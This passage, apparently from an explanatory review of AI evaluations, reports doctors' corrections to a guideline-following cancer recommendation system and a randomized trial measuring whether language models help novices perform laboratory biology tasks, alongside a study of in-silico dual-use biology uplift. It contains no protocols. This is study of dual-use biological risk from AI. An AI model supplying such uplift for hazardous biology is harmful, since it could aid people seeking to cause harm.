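In 49 of the 125 valid corrections to the recommendations, the doctor used clinical judgement to depart from the guideline. In one case, the system recommended a whole-body scan because it treated the patient's kidney failure and enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The doctor removed the scan because the cancer had not caused either problem. The rule stated the condition but not enough of its purpose to exclude this patient, a weakness it shared with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

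Al-Dajani and colleagues expect corrections like this to continue, because the system follows the guidelines strictly and real patients don't always fit them. They therefore keep a doctor involved to supply some of the nuance missing from the rules. Corrections affected fewer than 2 per cent of the recommendations, but that may underestimate what was missing. The only reviewer was not a cancer specialist, worked for the company that built the system, and saw its answers before making a judgement. An oncologist who planned each patient's tests independently would have provided a stricter comparison.

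### Novices in a laboratory

Most of these tests involve work on a screen, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help people with manual skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without help from a person. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

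The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was 68.8 per cent with models against 55.3 per cent without.

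So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

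The result was quite different for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks in biology from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A model's answer can provide most of what a written test requires, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out. Novices may also fail to notice when a model's answer is wrong. The laboratory trial mostly used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current models could help a beginner.

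Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. They had expected one task to be hard for novices because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Those participants had no mentor, but they had videos, equipment to practise on and as many attempts as they could fit into eight weeks.
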